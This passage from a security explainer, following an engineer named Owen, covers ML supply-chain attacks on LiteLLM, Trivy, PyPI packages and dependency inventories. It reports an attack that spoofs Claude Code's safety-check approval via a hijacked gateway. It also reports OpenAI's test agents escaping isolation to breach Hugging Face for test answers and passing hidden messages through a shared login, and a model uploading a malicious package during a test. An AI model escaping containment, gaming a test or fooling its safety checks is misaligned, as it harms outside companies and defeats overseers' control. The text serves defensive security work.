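Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a third route that starts from the most basic kind of account. A user creating a new key could give it access to any function, including those reserved for administrators, because LiteLLM didn't compare the request with the user's role. With this key, the user could edit their own record to become an administrator. They could also reach a feature that runs an administrator's Python code, and its restrictions on that code didn't work. Obsidian scored the full chain at 9.9. Its researchers trace the whole chain to the assumption, made in each part of the program, that an earlier part had already checked the request.

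They reported the flaws on 19 February 2026. Within days, LiteLLM's developers restricted the Python feature to administrators, which removed the direct route from an ordinary account to running code. But an ordinary user could still become an administrator, and LiteLLM deliberately lets administrators start programs on the server. This longer route stayed open until April. Version 1.83.14-stable was the first to include every fix, so Owen installs that or a later version instead of 1.83.7.

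Obsidian's researchers then sent the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, through a LiteLLM gateway they had taken over. When the developer typed only "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with an instruction to run a command on the developer's computer. Claude Code was in a mode that asks a model whether each action is safe, but the question went through the same gateway, and the researchers altered it so that the action looked approved.

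Brackwater's gateway handles drafts of customer emails, so an intruder there could insert a false promise of a refund but could not command a programming assistant. If Owen ever sends an assistant's traffic through it, he will have to add an arrow from the gateway to his laptop.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents used a chain of this kind to successfully attack a real company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and ran them in an isolated environment without the safeguards that normally block hacking. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

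OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure give enough detail to write the main steps in Owen's format.

| Weakness | Access needed | Access gained |
|---|---|---|
| A zero-day in Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages to the agents | The agents' normal route to packages | The internet |
| Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset | The internet | Accounts that could upload to Hugging Face |
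| Flaws in Hugging Face's processing of datasets | Permission to upload a dataset | Secrets from a processing worker, then code on 41 workers |
| Insufficient separation between a worker and its machine | Code on a worker | Full control of at least one machine, with cloud and cluster credentials |
| Credentials that opened other systems | Those credentials | Administrator-level control of one cluster and a foothold in another |

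Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its published packages were clean. But the agents downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's report. The companies' accounts agree on the route through Hugging Face, and OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its key findings.

OpenAI had interrupted an earlier version of this chain a few days before. In late June, agents in the same kind of test had taken over Artifactory through a different flaw. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI revoked their credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and stopped giving new research jobs the shared login. It resumed the tests on 7 July with the connection to Artifactory still in place, and the next day agents began using Artifactory to reach the internet again through another unknown flaw. After the break-in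 OpenAI removed Artifactory from that environment, which also protects against any undiscovered flaws in Artifactory.

Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. Hugging Face thinks AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace a failed one faster. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its analysis, noticed that whenever the agents made a destructive request to a cloud service, they marked it as a trial run. He thought they were mapping what they could do, which is close to what Owen is doing with his table.

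OpenAI's report warns that attack paths combining several flaws "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". It recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

### Putting numbers on a chain

Owen can use rough probabilities to compare fixes. The figures below are invented, and they follow JFrog's registry chain at Brackwater over one year.

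| Step | Chance if the earlier steps succeed | With separate registry credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Dana loads a hostile model | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Its code runs on the notebook server | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The intruder finds credentials that can change the registry | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The intruder replaces the champion model | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The model server loads it and runs the code | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Whole chain** | **about 14%** | **about 3%** |

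He multiplies the figures above the last row to fill it in (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.136), so cutting any one of them to a quarter cuts the probability of the whole chain to a quarter. Owen therefore looks for the step he can reduce by a large proportion with the least effort, wherever it comes in the chain. Setting up separate registry credentials took him an afternoon. Training Dana to recognise hostile models would take longer and might only halve the first figure, which would leave the probability of the whole chain at about 7%.

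The calculation goes wrong if he estimates each step's probability as if the steps were independent. Suppose he also requires a second account to approve a new champion, and guesses that this lowers the fourth step to 0.2. The product falls to about 0.8%. But if he saves the passwords for both accounts in one file on the notebook server, the second account adds no protection, because an intruder who finds one password has the other too. The fourth step is then nearly certain once the third has succeeded, and the true figure is about 3.8%, five times his estimate.

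In Obsidian's demonstration with Claude Code, the model's reply and the safety check both depended on one gateway. OpenAI's shared Artifactory login created the same problem. It was meant for downloading packages, but the agents also used it to leave one another messages and, in June, as a starting point for gaining administrator rights. When one credential opens two steps of an attack, Owen counts them as one step.

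Retries also make a chain more likely to succeed than it looks. If an intruder has five separate ways to get registry credentials, each with a 0.2 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This raises the whole chain's chance of success from 3% to about 11%. Trying the same method five times would not have this effect, because whatever stopped the first attempt would probably stop the rest. Thousands of failures did not stop the agents at Hugging Face because they kept finding different things to try.

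Owen's percentages are guesses, and this chain is only one of several that reach the model server, so he doesn't present 14% to anyone as Brackwater's risk. The comparison between two fixes is more reliable. If separate credentials cut the third step's probability to a quarter of what it was, and the other steps stay the same, the whole chain's probability also falls to a quarter, whatever the other four figures are.

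### Which chains attackers have used

Most of these chains come from researchers, who choose the target, set it up themselves and can stop once they have demonstrated the attack. Their work shows that the steps can be combined, but not how often criminals find a server where every step would work.

| Chain | Evidence | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow recipe to notebook server | JFrog's demonstration; public demonstration code | MLflow 2.10.0; isolated notebook output |
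| Public model to registry to colleagues | JFrog's scenario; JFrog has seen malicious models aimed at data scientists on Hugging Face | No single update; separate credentials and data-only formats |
| Uploaded model to serving host | JFrog's tests on KServe and Seldon Core | No single update; isolation of each model |
| Triton error message to control of the server | Wiz's research; its account reports no attacks | Version 25.07; 25.08 for later flaws |
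| Starlette flaw to code on the LiteLLM gateway | Horizon3.ai's tests; real attacks on each flaw | LiteLLM 1.83.7 and Starlette 1.0.1 |
| Ordinary LiteLLM account to administrator to code | Obsidian's demonstration | LiteLLM 1.83.14-stable |
| Isolated test environment to Hugging Face's clusters | A real break-in | Hugging Face's repairs to dataset processing; OpenAI's removal of Artifactory |

The entry for Starlette and LiteLLM is the hardest to judge. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that CISA confirmed in June that attackers were using the LiteLLM flaw. CISA added the Starlette flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in September. Each KEV entry covers one vulnerability, so the two entries don't prove that attackers combined the flaws. An attacker with a stolen key could have used the LiteLLM flaw alone,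 and the Starlette flaw affects many other programs. Attackers have probably combined the two by now, though, since Horizon3.ai described the combination in June.

Owen puts the LiteLLM update first, because attackers are already using its flaws and the gateway holds his most valuable keys. The read-only storage key and the separate registry account come next, because they take little effort and block several attack paths at once, although nobody has reported an attack by that route on a company quite like Brackwater. He updates the gateway that evening and then tries to find every other copy of Starlette on his servers. He has no list of installed packages, so he has to log in to each machine and look.

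## How trusted ML packages were turned against their users

When Owen updated the gateway, his server downloaded LiteLLM and its dependencies from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that distributes most Python software. He had checked that the new version fixed the flaws he worried about, but not whether anyone had added anything else. For a few hours on 24 March 2026, and again on 21 October, the newest LiteLLM on PyPI contained a program that stole passwords and keys. People who updated during those hours, perhaps because they try to update promptly as Owen does, installed it.

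LiteLLM is an obvious target for attackers because companies run it on machines that hold keys to several model providers. Many other packages also depend on it, so it ends up on computers whose owners never chose to install it.

### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source tool for checking software for known flaws. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their own product. The machines that run these builds often hold the credentials for publishing the product, so an attacker who controls Trivy may be able to steal those credentials.

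Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February. Attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions, the code-hosting site's service for running automated jobs, and stole a token with broad privileges. Stricter settings on those jobs would have prevented the theft. Trivy's developers disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but they missed some, so the attackers kept their access. Replacing all of them would probably have ended the attack 18 days before it reached Trivy's users.

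On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also moved nearly all the version tags of the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub Actions to malicious code. A tag is a label for one state of a project's code, and anyone with enough access can move it to another. Build jobs that specified a familiar version number therefore received malicious code, although their owners had changed nothing. The attackers had copied the original authors' names, dates and messages onto the new code. Their program ran first and then let the real scan finish, so the results looked normal.

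Users could have avoided the moved tags by pinning the dependency, or fixing it to one exact version. They needed to pin it by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, because an attacker can't make the same hash point to different code.

LiteLLM's developers hadn't pinned Trivy at all. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name two further weaknesses in LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated process that builds and publishes each new version. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner had access to secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets were also permanent credentials, which a thief could use from any computer until somebody cancelled them.

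The exact route from Trivy to LiteLLM is uncertain. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* sampled LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March and found the clean Trivy 0.69.3 in every run it sampled. LiteLLM's GitHub jobs didn't use the component with the moved tags either. Boost's researchers still think Trivy is the likely source, because a developer or another job could have downloaded the malicious release directly, but they couldn't identify the machine. They also found that LiteLLM's security-testing job had access to more than 230 secrets, so separating the steps would have been worthwhile whichever program the attackers used.

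The attackers used LiteLLM's publishing credentials to upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, bypassing the project's release pipeline. They uploaded version 1.82.8 13 minutes later. Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's code repository, but PyPI accepted both because the credentials were valid. PyPI's Trusted Publishing is safer because it gives a project's release pipeline a short-lived credential for each upload. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack. If it had done so earlier, the pipeline would have held no permanent PyPI password to steal.

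The attackers call themselves TeamPCP. According to Aqua Security, the group was already known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems, including open Ray dashboards. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers keep such a campaign going by using credentials stolen from one package's users to tamper with the next package. The same campaign produced malicious versions of telnyx, another popular Python package.

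### Why the code ran in programs that never used LiteLLM

In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the attackers hid malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. The code ran only when someone started the gateway or another program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and added a startup hook, which is code that Python runs every time it starts.

Python keeps installed packages in a folder called site-packages. Before it runs a program, it loads a built-in module called site, which reads every .pth file in that folder. These files mostly list other folders where Python should look for packages, but if a line begins with "import", Python executes it. Some developer tools rely on this, for example to start measuring a program before its first line runs.

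The attackers added a .pth file to the LiteLLM package, and installing the package copied the file into site-packages. Suppose someone had installed version 1.82.8 on a machine where an unrelated Python script emails them every night about free disk space. Each night, Python would have run the attackers' code before the first line of that script.

The installer, pip, is itself a Python program, so running it also triggers the hook. Dholakia and Jaffer suggested that LiteLLM's users check the installed version with a pip command, which would have run the malicious code again on an infected machine. Their other suggestion, searching the folder for the file by name, is safer because it doesn't start Python.

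In JFrog's terms, this is an inherent vulnerability because Python is behaving as documented. A user can start Python with an option that skips the site module, but Python then can't find most installed packages, so few programs would work. A startup hook affects only the Python environment that contains it, so keeping each program in its own environment or container exposes fewer programs to it.

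The hook also led to the attack's discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how one of the company's engineers found it while using Cursor, a programming editor with built-in AI, where a plugin had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The hook started a second copy of Python to carry out the theft. That copy read the same .pth file and started another, and the copies multiplied until the machine crashed. Without this bug in the malicious program, the engineer would have had little reason to investigate, and the theft might have gone on for much longer.

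A researcher posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. By then the attackers controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive. At 12:49 they used it to close the warning, and they made 70 of the company's private repositories public a few minutes later. Boost's researchers counted 334 comments under the warning, 293 of them stock phrases such as thanks for a helpful tip. The comments came from 123 accounts, most of them years old and apparently stolen from real developers.

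The attackers could hide any warning on LiteLLM's own project page from its users. PyPI's separate button for reporting malware still worked, and 13 people used it.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

PyPI quarantined both versions, which means it stopped people from downloading them while its staff investigated. The sources disagree about when.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
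| Dholakia and Jaffer | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI's download data | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

Hnyk's figures come from Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*.

PyPI's figure is the most credible because its staff handled the quarantine and their timeline fits the other evidence. They received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which would be about 11:58, ten minutes after the warning on GitHub. If either of the shorter figures were right, PyPI would have quarantined the packages before it received the first report.

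The difference matters to anyone checking old records, because a search limited to the 40 minutes after 10:39 would miss every installation between about 11:19 and 13:11. Dholakia and Jaffer avoid this problem by telling users to check everything installed up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the files.

None of these figures is a count of victims. PyPI's staff compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute and estimated that 40 to 50% of all installations weren't pinned to a version and so took the newest one. People who had pinned an older version received nothing malicious. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them set no version limit that would have excluded the malicious releases. Even a careful user of one of those packages could therefore have received LiteLLM 1.82.8 without installing it directly.

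People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe in March because the image used pinned versions. The official image was not the safer choice in October, though many of them had probably concluded from March that it was.

### A master key that nobody revoked

The second attack on LiteLLM began with a mistake made five months earlier. On 27 May, somebody at the company published a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to a copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool the company used for running AI agents, not the master key to a customer's gateway. Colleagues quickly noticed, overwrote the file and noted that they had to revoke the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

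*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes what an attacker did with the key 136 days later. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds the exact times in UTC.

| Date and time | Step | Control that was absent or failed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key | Revoking the key as well as removing the file |
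| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the agent tool and copies a GitHub token from it | A separate account for the tool, limited to the repositories it needed |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker runs jobs on temporary branches that send out stored secrets, including two engineers' tokens | Keeping secrets away from jobs on unapproved branches |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository | A protection that the organisation's owner couldn't switch off alone |
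| 21 October, before 11:39 | The attacker starts a release with one engineer's token and approves it with the other's | Approval from a device in LiteLLM's office, which the company had suspended that week |
| 21 October, 11:39 | The pipeline builds, signs and publishes version 1.107.0 | A check that the source code came from LiteLLM's own repository |

The worst of these failures was probably the GitHub token's excessive access. The agent tool only needed to propose code changes, but its token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had all the owner's permissions. Two-factor authentication was working as intended, but it didn't stop the attacker from using the token to make sensitive changes, because GitHub had issued the token after the owner passed the check and didn't ask for a second factor again.

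One control, LiteLLM's requirement that changes be approved, held for a while. The attacker first proposed a change to the release repository but couldn't get the approvals, so they used the owner's token to override the requirement. The override was much more conspicuous, and somebody watching for changes to the repository's protections would have had up to an hour and a half to react before the release, but nobody at LiteLLM noticed.

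Normally, one authorised LiteLLM engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only on a physical device in the office approves it. LiteLLM had suspended this rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, but Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. If so, keeping the rule would have forced the attacker to make one more conspicuous change but might not have stopped the release.

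The lookalike repository belonged to an organisation called "Berri-AI", while LiteLLM's real organisation is "BerriAI". A person reading the pipeline's settings could easily have missed the hyphen, but a program comparing the address with an approved one would have caught it, provided the attacker couldn't change that program too.

LiteLLM (2026) confirms that its own pipeline signed the result. Anyone who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong, because it was genuine.

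### Finding and removing version 1.107.0

Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the malicious version at 12:06, 27 minutes after its publication. It was just after five in the morning on the US west coast, and LiteLLM's team learned of the problem only shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, about 104 minutes after the malicious version appeared.

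The pipeline had also published container images at 11:46, and these stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the image store. The affected labels included "latest" and "main-stable", so a server that fetched the "stable" image during that time could have received the malicious one. An on-call engineer with permission to withdraw both the package and the images could have saved about an hour. The attacker had deleted the records of the release jobs at 11:53, which must have made the investigation harder.

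Singh (2026) reports in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that version 1.107.0 contained two startup hooks. One was a .pth file that stole credentials, as in March. The other was sitecustomize.py, which Python also loads automatically at startup and which contained a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get back in. A user who knew about the March attack and deleted only the .pth file would have left the backdoor in place.

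Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads of the October release. That is fewer per minute than PyPI's March figure, perhaps because more users had started pinning LiteLLM, although Wiz and PyPI may have counted differently. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud logins could reach. Wiz thinks the attacker wanted to run models at the victims' expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in through this release. Nobody has identified the October attacker, whereas Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

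LiteLLM's developers had fixed much of what failed in March by separating the steps of their pipeline, pinning the tools it used and ending their reliance on a permanent PyPI credential. These changes may be why the October attacker took over the pipeline, since stealing an upload password was no longer enough. The fixes protected the pipeline from a malicious tool running inside it but did little against somebody who could log in as its owner.

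In both attacks, the developers had found the leak in good time and begun the right response, but did not finish it. Trivy's developers knew about the February break-in but missed some credentials when they replaced the rest. LiteLLM's developers knew about the exposed key but forgot to revoke it.

### Other packages attacked in 2026 and before

On 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework, the Python package that installs Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), version 1.26.1 was uploaded at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. Neither was available by 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that users were exposed for about 45 minutes and that the package normally has about 190,000 downloads a month.

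Both versions used .pth startup hooks with different file names. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) cites the security company SafeDep, which found that the program copied saved passwords and, on Microsoft's cloud, also requested new temporary credentials in the name of the machine or build job it was running on. Owen keeps a list of every secret stored on each server, but it wouldn't include credentials that didn't exist until the malicious program requested them. He would have to check which credentials each machine is allowed to request.

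Aikido considers automated builds the most exposed, because they often install packages from scratch and have access to deployment credentials. A build job with a loose requirement, such as "1.26 or later", could have fetched a malicious version automatically, while a developer who had installed version 1.26.0 the day before and did nothing that evening was safe.

By 22 November, Microsoft had not explained how the attackers got permission to publish, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). Nobody outside the company can therefore tell which control failed or whether the repair was sufficient.

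In May, attackers published a malicious version (2.4.6) of mistralai, the Python package for using the models of the French company Mistral AI. Aikido discovered it on 11 May as part of a larger campaign that also hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. According to a notice LiteLLM published to reassure its own users, the malicious code ran when a program imported mistralai. Someone who installed the package but never imported it would have escaped, unlike users of the packages with startup hooks.

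In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's daily test builds depended on a package of the same name from PyTorch's own server, but pip installed the PyPI copy instead, so the attacker didn't need to steal credentials. In December 2024, attackers exploited a mistake in the build scripts of Ultralytics, which makes popular software for recognising objects in images, and added a cryptocurrency miner to two releases. After the project removed them, the attackers used an upload token that was still valid to publish two more malicious releases.

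In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public repository during a cybersecurity test. A misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet.

### How many attacks needed an unknown flaw

| Case in 2026 | Entry point | Credential stolen | Time available | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March | Misconfigured GitHub jobs | A privileged GitHub token | About 3 hours 20 minutes for the release; up to 12 hours for the moved tags | Trivy's developers |
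| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March | Probably the malicious Trivy release | LiteLLM's publishing credentials | 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI | An engineer at FutureSearch whose machine crashed |
| mistralai 2.4.6, May | Not covered in LiteLLM's notice | Not covered in LiteLLM's notice | Not covered in LiteLLM's notice | Aikido |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October | An exposed master key | The GitHub owner's token, then two engineers' tokens | 104 minutes on PyPI; 154 minutes for the images | A researcher at Upwind |
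| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November | Unknown | Unknown, but the attackers could publish | About 45 minutes | Several security companies |

In the three cases with a known or probable entry point, the attackers needed no zero-day. They used a misconfiguration and credentials that somebody had left valid. The causes of the other two cases aren't established here. The older cases fit the same pattern. The torchtriton attacker took advantage of the way pip chose between two sources, and a researcher had reported the kind of mistake in Ultralytics's scripts months before anyone exploited it.

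If Owen had installed one of these packages, his recent work on MLflow and the gateway wouldn't have protected him, because pip would have fetched the malicious code at his request and run it with his permissions. Installing updates quickly is the right response to a known flaw, but here it made people more likely to install a malicious release. In every case with a known discoverer, someone outside Brackwater noticed the problem first, and in March they noticed only because of a crash.

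Owen can't repair Trivy's build jobs or LiteLLM's approval rules, but he recognises one of LiteLLM's mistakes from his own inventory. In the row for the pipeline's code repository, he had noted that the history still contains a deleted file with an old access token in it, and had marked this as something to tidy up when he had time. He logs in, finds that the token still works, and revokes it. Then he does the same with the former contractor's token for the notebook server.

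## What an inventory of ML dependencies must contain

To find every copy of Starlette, Owen had to log in to each machine. He had time to do that for a known flaw, but a malicious release like LiteLLM's starts stealing credentials as soon as Python runs, and he would want to find it within an hour. His first inventory covered Brackwater's own features, accounts and secrets. He now starts a second, which covers everything Brackwater runs that other people made.

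Supply-chain risk management means knowing what an organisation depends on, deciding which suppliers to trust, and reacting when one of them fails. It can't cover a component that nobody has listed. A bill of materials lists components in a form that programs can read and search. A software bill of materials (SBOM) covers software components, and an ML-BOM adds models and datasets.

### What to record for each component

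Owen records six things for every entry. He uses the exact version to check whether a warning applies to Brackwater, and the hash to check whether a file has changed under the same name and version number. The source is the site or supplier the dependency came from. The owner is the person at Brackwater who can decide to remove it, and the use is the service that will stop if it is removed. Access lists the secrets and data that a malicious version could reach, so Owen knows which secrets he would have to replace.

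Some kinds of component also need a detail that is easy to forget.

| Component | Example at Brackwater | Detail to add | Question it answers in an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Python packages | XGBoost | The version installed, as well as the range requested | Is the bad version on any machine? |
| Indirect Python packages | Starlette | The package that brought it in | What has to change to remove it? |
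| GPU libraries | NVIDIA's CUDA, which the email sorter uses | The driver version on the machine underneath | Is the flaw in the container or the machine? |
| Container images | The model server's image | The image's hash, because a label such as "latest" can move | What was running on the day of the attack? |
| Build tools and scanners | Picklescan | The secrets available to the job that runs it | Which credentials could it have stolen? |
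| Models and their parents | The email sorter's base model | Every known ancestor | Does anything here come from a flagged model? |
| Adapters | The email sorter's adapter | The base model it was made for | Which models contain it? |
| Tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads | The email sorter's tokenizer | Its own hash, apart from the weights | Has the model's input changed? |
| Prompt templates and wrapper code | Instructions for drafting replies | The last approved change | Why are the answers different if the weights are the same? |
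| Datasets | Delivery records | The date of the copy used for training | Which models learned from altered records? |
| Hosted services | Model providers, address lookup | The data sent and the key used | Which keys need replacing, and whose data was exposed? |

Hosted models are the weakest entries in the inventory because Owen has no file to hash. A provider could replace the model behind a name, and he would have to detect the change from the new model's answers.

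### One fine-tuned model in two formats

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX's ML-BOM treats a model as a type of component and attaches a model card, a structured description of how the model was trained and where it works badly. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile for models and a separate profile for datasets, and connects entries through named relationships such as "trained on".

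Suppose Dana merges the adapter into the email sorter's base model and trains the merged model on 3,000 old customer emails. Owen would write the new model's entry like this in each format.

| Information | Owen's entry | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and type | email-sorter | `name`, with the type `machine-learning-model` | `name` of an `AIPackage` |
| Version | 1.2.0 | `version` | `packageVersion` |
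| Hash | SHA-256 of the safetensors file | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Parents | Base model and adapter, each with its exact version | `pedigree.ancestors` | A `descendantOf` relationship to each |
| Training data | 3,000 emails, copied in September | A component of type `data` | A `trainedOn` relationship to a `DatasetPackage` |
| Training method | Fine-tuning on labelled emails | `modelCard.modelParameters` | `informationAboutTraining` |
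| Known limits | English only | `modelCard.considerations` | `limitation` |

GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for checking AI bills of materials automatically, uses the same CycloneDX fields for the model's type, training method and data.

SPDX and CycloneDX differ in small ways. SPDX distinguishes training data from testing data, whereas CycloneDX's model card puts both in one list. CycloneDX has a section for outside services and the data sent to them, but SPDX 3.0 has no dedicated profile for these. Neither format has a special type for an adapter or a prompt template, so whoever compiles the inventory has to enter a template as an ordinary file.

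Neither format has a standard field for the secrets a component can reach, although Owen would need that information first after a theft. He could add a custom field, but another company's software won't be able to interpret it. Instead, he adds the server's name to each entry so that he can look up that server's secrets in his first inventory.

The formats also can't confirm that an entry is true. If an uploader names the wrong parent model, the ML-BOM will contain the error and still conform to the format.

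An inventory made from the finished container shows which version of each dependency was installed, whereas one made from source code before the build shows only what the developers asked for, which may be "LiteLLM, any version".

### Flagged models that people still use

Few developers seem to track the models they depend on. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026. Some could run code when loaded or used, and others had hidden changes to their structure. The study searched GitHub for each model's exact name, then used Hugging Face's data to find related models and Spaces, small public applications hosted on the site.

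| Where the flagged models turned up | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| As the parent of another model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

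One flagged sentiment-analysis model appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. People had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. Scanners had not checked most of the 24, so the pages for those unscanned models showed no warning. A user who had recorded the parent model's name could have found the warning on the parent's page.

These figures are a rough measure of exposure. A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone loaded the model, and the model mentioned most often was a test model that Hugging Face uses in automated checks. The automated scanners that flagged the models also make mistakes. But the search missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name while running.

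Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 Python files to see how developers load these models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a check of a hash or the model's origin before loading. They identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter for that model's flaw, and judged 553 of them unsafe.

That last result probably overstates the danger. The study counted PyTorch code as unsafe if it didn't mention `weights_only`, but newer versions of PyTorch turn that protection on by default. The same line of code can therefore be dangerous or fairly safe, depending on which version is installed. A good inventory records that version, which often can't be determined from source code alone.

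The study also gives some indication of how complete ML-BOMs are likely to be. Only 22.2% of the flagged models named a parent. Many of the others may not have one, so their records aren't necessarily incomplete. But software that builds an ML-BOM from Hugging Face's tags will miss every parent that an uploader left out. Nguyen and colleagues describe AI bills of materials as still at an early stage in recording security and origin.

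### Tampering that leaves the weights unchanged

A correct hash of the weights doesn't guarantee that users see what the model produced. Most models run inside a wrapper, a program that builds the prompt and tidies up the answer, often using a settings file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed only these two files. Their wrapper altered the finished answer if a hidden marker inside it matched values in the settings file. Someone inspecting only one of the files would have had trouble spotting the change.

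Tests of this on 15 models used harmless changes, such as an added banner. On the five models in the main test, the change succeeded 91 to 100% of the time. Against four defences, including scanning the wrapper and filtering suspicious text, it still succeeded 68 to 82% of the time.

The models' scores hardly moved. On a standard test of judging film reviews, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. Dana would probably miss a change like this if she tested only whether the email sorter chose the right subject.

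The figures for the defences are less informative than they look. One of the four, a signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or settings file, couldn't have detected the change. The success rate fell in that test too, so some of the decline probably came from how the researchers displayed or read the answers. The hidden version of the attack also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, and an outsider who can put one there may already have easier ways to do harm.

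The point holds without those numbers, because a wrapper is a program and can change any answer that passes through it. Arif and colleagues conclude that a signature blocks their attack if it covers the wrapper and settings file as well as the model. Owen therefore hashes everything that shapes an answer. At Brackwater this includes the instructions for drafting customer replies, the code that rounds arrival times, and his own checks in LiteLLM. If a hash changes without approval, he has reason to investigate.

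A team building an inventory of ML dependencies can't rely on a supplier's SBOM, because CISA's guidance lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code, although it may include configuration files that matter for security.

### What official guidance recommends

CISA and its partner agencies published their SBOM guidance on 29 July 2026 to replace a 2021 version. The old version covered only top-level dependencies, the components a product uses directly. The new one recommends listing all dependencies, including indirect ones, with a hash for each. It also recommends that SBOM authors issue a new SBOM with every release and distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The document states that it creates no new requirements.

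According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA argued as early as 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and their data. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a separate, detailed list of what an SBOM for AI should contain, the first G7 guidance on the subject. Its seven groups of entries cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. A model's entry should give its producer, version, hash, parent models and training method. The list includes tokenizers as an example but has no separate entry for prompt templates.

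The G7 list is voluntary too. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect.

Two older publications come from NIST, the US standards institute. SP 800-161, revised in 2022, is a general guide to supply-chain risk, from choosing suppliers to writing contracts. SP 800-218A, from July 2024, adds AI practices to NIST's advice on secure software development, such as tracking where a model and its components came from. It is meant for buyers as well as makers of AI systems. US federal agencies may have to follow NIST's guidance, but a private company like Brackwater doesn't have to unless it has signed a contract that requires it.

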